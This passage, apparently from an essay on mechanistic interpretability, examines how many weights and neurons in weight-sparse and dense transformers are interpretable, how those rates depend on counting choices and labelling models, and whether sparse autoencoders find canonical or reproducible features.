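| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

For the robust rate, the average score over ten new pieces of text must be at least 0.75 and reliably better than the score of an uninterpretable weight.

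The first column makes the dense models look better than they are because it reports the best of 100 rules on the text that produced them. Suppose one weight has a rule with a true score of 0.95, while another has many rules with true scores around 0.6. If measurement error is about 0.1 either way, the first weight will pass on almost any text. The second may pass on the original text if one of its rules happens to score 0.15 too high, but that rule will score about 0.6 on new text. Dense models have more weights of the second kind. Lasting differences between weights accounted for 85–90% of the variation in their scores in the sparse models but 47% in Pythia, where about half of the variation depended on the choice of text.

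Stricter testing widens the gap between sparse and dense models, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write, but only if the gap is measured as a ratio. For Drori's two models, which make the fairest comparison, the sparse rate is 1.6 times the dense rate in the first column and 6.4 times in the last, while the difference is about 8 percentage points in all three columns. Between OpenAI's model and Pythia, the difference shrinks from 25 points to 15. Sparse training seems to produce more weights with a stable description, but most nonzero weights in both sparse models still fail.

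Dense models are also at a disadvantage because removing one of their weights rarely does much, which leaves little for a rule to explain. Among sparse-model weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001, about a quarter were robustly interpretable. The sample from Pythia contained no weights with an effect that large. But the sparse models also did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size, so effect size can't fully explain the difference.

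The absolute rates depend heavily on which language model writes the rules. Repeating the analysis with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger language models produced higher rates. The four models being tested still ranked in the same order when the rule-writing model or the pass mark changed. The conclusion that sparse models have more readable weights is therefore much more reliable than any particular percentage.

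#### Readable weights that the rules miss

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe their figures as a lower bound because the rules can use only nearby tokens. Such rules can't easily express that a phrase refers to a person, or keep track of something over a long stretch of text. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote while a string is still open. A rule for this weight that could use only the current token scored −0.98, because a quote mark by itself could be opening or closing a string. A rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83, which is high enough to pass. Other weights might pass if the rules could use even more context. The figures are a lower bound only in this respect, since the test can also pass rules that are too broad.

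#### Why the published figures differ

In their abstract, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that 12 to 31% of weights in sparse models are interpretable. This range matches no column of their results, and they do not explain how they arrived at it. It may come from an earlier run. The abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. Those ranges match the middle column, for a single new text. The introduction to the July paper also mentions "up to 20–30%", but only for weights with a large effect. The robust rates of 15.0% and 9.6% are the best to use because they depend least on a lucky choice of text.

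The claim that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation counts the zeros, which are trivial to explain because they do nothing. About 99% of the weights in OpenAI's model are zero, so the explained share would be about 99% even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights. Adding the 15% of nonzero weights that pass raises it only to 99.15%.

### From weights to neurons

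We can't convert a rate for weights into a rate for neurons. In OpenAI's model, neuron 1863 is mostly active on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Each weight got its own rule, and the rules cover single digits, two-digit numbers, three-digit numbers, numbers in general and some other cases. One could count these as one concept or as several that happen to share the name "number".

Having several kinds of input doesn't make a neuron polysemantic. Neuron 2461 in Drori's sparse model has one fairly clear meaning, since it is active on speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced", but describing its inputs takes many rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 strongest of its 86 input weights. Six respond to speech verbs and push the activation up. Three respond to verbs such as "thought" and "believed" and push it down, which helps separate speaking from thinking. One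 does the same for "would" and "could", seven respond to punctuation, and three have narrower rules. The neuron's nonlinearity turns strongly negative inputs into values close to zero, so for later layers most of these weights only help keep the activation near zero when there is no speech verb.

Conversely, a neuron can be a mixture even if each of its input weights has a simple rule, for example when four weights each respond to a different, unrelated word.

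For the number neuron, it would be more useful to check how the rest of the model uses it. Later blocks receive only one value from the neuron at each token, so they can use it to tell "7" from "1984" only if it is more active on one than on the other. One could swap its activations between the two and see whether any prediction changes. If none changes, the model uses the neuron as if both were the same concept, whatever rules its input weights follow. If predictions change, the activation's strength carries information about the length of the number, so "number" is an incomplete label.

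### How the count depends on the grain

The same problem arises with the node in the bracket-counting circuit whose activation is lowest outside lists, higher in flat lists and highest in nested lists. Suppose 80% of tokens are outside any list, 15% are in flat lists and 5% are in nested ones. With a threshold between the outside and flat-list levels, the node detects lists perfectly, but only a quarter of its firings are in nested lists. With a threshold between the flat-list and nested-list levels, it detects nested lists perfectly, but it misses three quarters of the tokens inside lists. Each label is correct at only one of these thresholds, and neither describes everything the node does.

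The count also depends on how we treat the sign of the activation. The layer 10 write to channel 83 has opposite signs for double and single quotes, so it could count as one concept, the type of quote, or as two. The neuron that is most positive on `for` and most negative on `sorted` is harder to treat as one concept, though a programmer might connect the two because loops often run over sorted lists. Lin and colleagues avoid the question by labelling the two signs separately.

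The table shows how many of four units would count as monosemantic under broad and narrow concepts. The units are the quote write, the bracket node, the number neuron and the neuron for `for` and `sorted`. The broad concepts are "quote type", "list depth", "number" and the two Python words. The narrow ones are the individual kinds of quote, list and number.

| | Broad concepts | Narrow concepts |
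|---|---|---|
| Whole units | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Each sign separately | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The same four units can therefore be 0%, 67%, 75% or 100% monosemantic depending on the counting method, even if everyone agrees on when they are active. These units were picked as examples, and many units in a random sample might get the same result under every method. But a rate means little unless researchers choose the counting method before they look at the units.

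The labelling software can also determine how broad a concept is. When Lin and colleagues used existing programs to label the Python model, they got descriptions such as "snippets of code". That description fits every unit in a model trained only on code, so by that standard every unit would be monosemantic. They wrote a new program for Python, which produced labels such as "for loop and its iterable". They also simplified the test code by removing or replacing words that the model had not learned, because the strongest activations had otherwise been uninterpretable. That is sensible for a public reference, but the share of units that pass would probably be higher on the simplified code than on ordinary Python.

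A comparison between two models is more reliable than either model's pass rate alone, as long as the same people or programs label both at the same level of detail. A labeler who prefers broad concepts will find more monosemantic units in both dense and sparse models.

### Whether there is a correct set of units

If networks had a single correct list of concepts, researchers could use it to decide what counts as one concept. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs provide such a list. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

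To test completeness, they compared SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The smallest had 768 features and the next had 1,536. Of those 1,536, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction of the model's activations, so they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. The other features mostly overlapped with ones it already had, and adding them tended to make the reconstruction worse.

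Larger SAEs also tend to have features that combine simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. Training favours the nine combinations because fewer features are active at once, even though the combinations contain no new information.

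Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a first one, which had 49,152 features. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four simpler ones on average. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

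This shows that many features are partly composite, but not that they are entirely so. The simpler directions accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original ones. The rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German physicists. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

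Single neurons avoid part of this problem because they are the same for everyone who studies a model, whereas researchers choose an SAE's size after the model is finished and can get different features as a result. But someone still chose the model's width, which may affect how finely its neurons divide concepts, much as an SAE's size does. A wider version of OpenAI's model might have a separate neuron for two-digit numbers, while a narrower one might use a single neuron for numbers and dates. Researchers could check this by training the same sparse model at several widths and seeing which units split. If most of them did, a count of concepts would apply only to the model it came from, at that size.

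### What "natural" could mean

On the weakest reading, a natural concept is one that people find easy to name, but this doesn't determine which of two pairs of concepts in the string-closing circuit is the natural one. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, neuron 863 is active on double quotes and neuron 2790 on single quotes. These neurons write to two residual channels, 985 for any quote and 460 for its type. If d and s are the activations of the two neurons, the channels hold something like d + s and d − s. Both pairs carry the same information, and "any quote" and "which quote" are as easy to name as "double quote" and "single quote".

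How the model uses the information helps to decide. With the sum in one channel and the difference in another, the layer 10 attention head can find the opening quote with one weight and copy its type with another. At that point in the model, "any quote" and "which quote" are the more natural pair in the sense that they match the distinctions the next step depends on. For a step that had to respond only to double quotes, d alone would be more useful.

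Another test is whether a concept reappears when training is repeated from a different random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this starting point. They paired features across the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the input directions and the output directions. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy, but it had almost nothing in common with its partner in the other SAE.

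The amount of overlap depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller SAEs with a different sparsity rule and found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that rule. These results concern SAEs trained on one fixed model, so they don't show how much the neurons of separately trained sparse models would differ.

There is little evidence on whether the same units recur across sparse models. Gao and colleagues found a channel for quote type in the string-closing model and another in the sparse model that they connected to a dense one with bridges. But both times they were looking for quote type, on the same task. A stronger test would match all the units of several sparse models by their activity on the same text, without choosing a concept first.

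By these standards, a natural concept need not have a common name. One example is the bridged model's channel for lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`. Few people would list those three words as a concept, but the model has to predict which lines end in a colon. The density of opening brackets, which channel 1249 seems to hold, is another example. Dense models also fail on long lists, so they too may rely on something closer to density than to depth.
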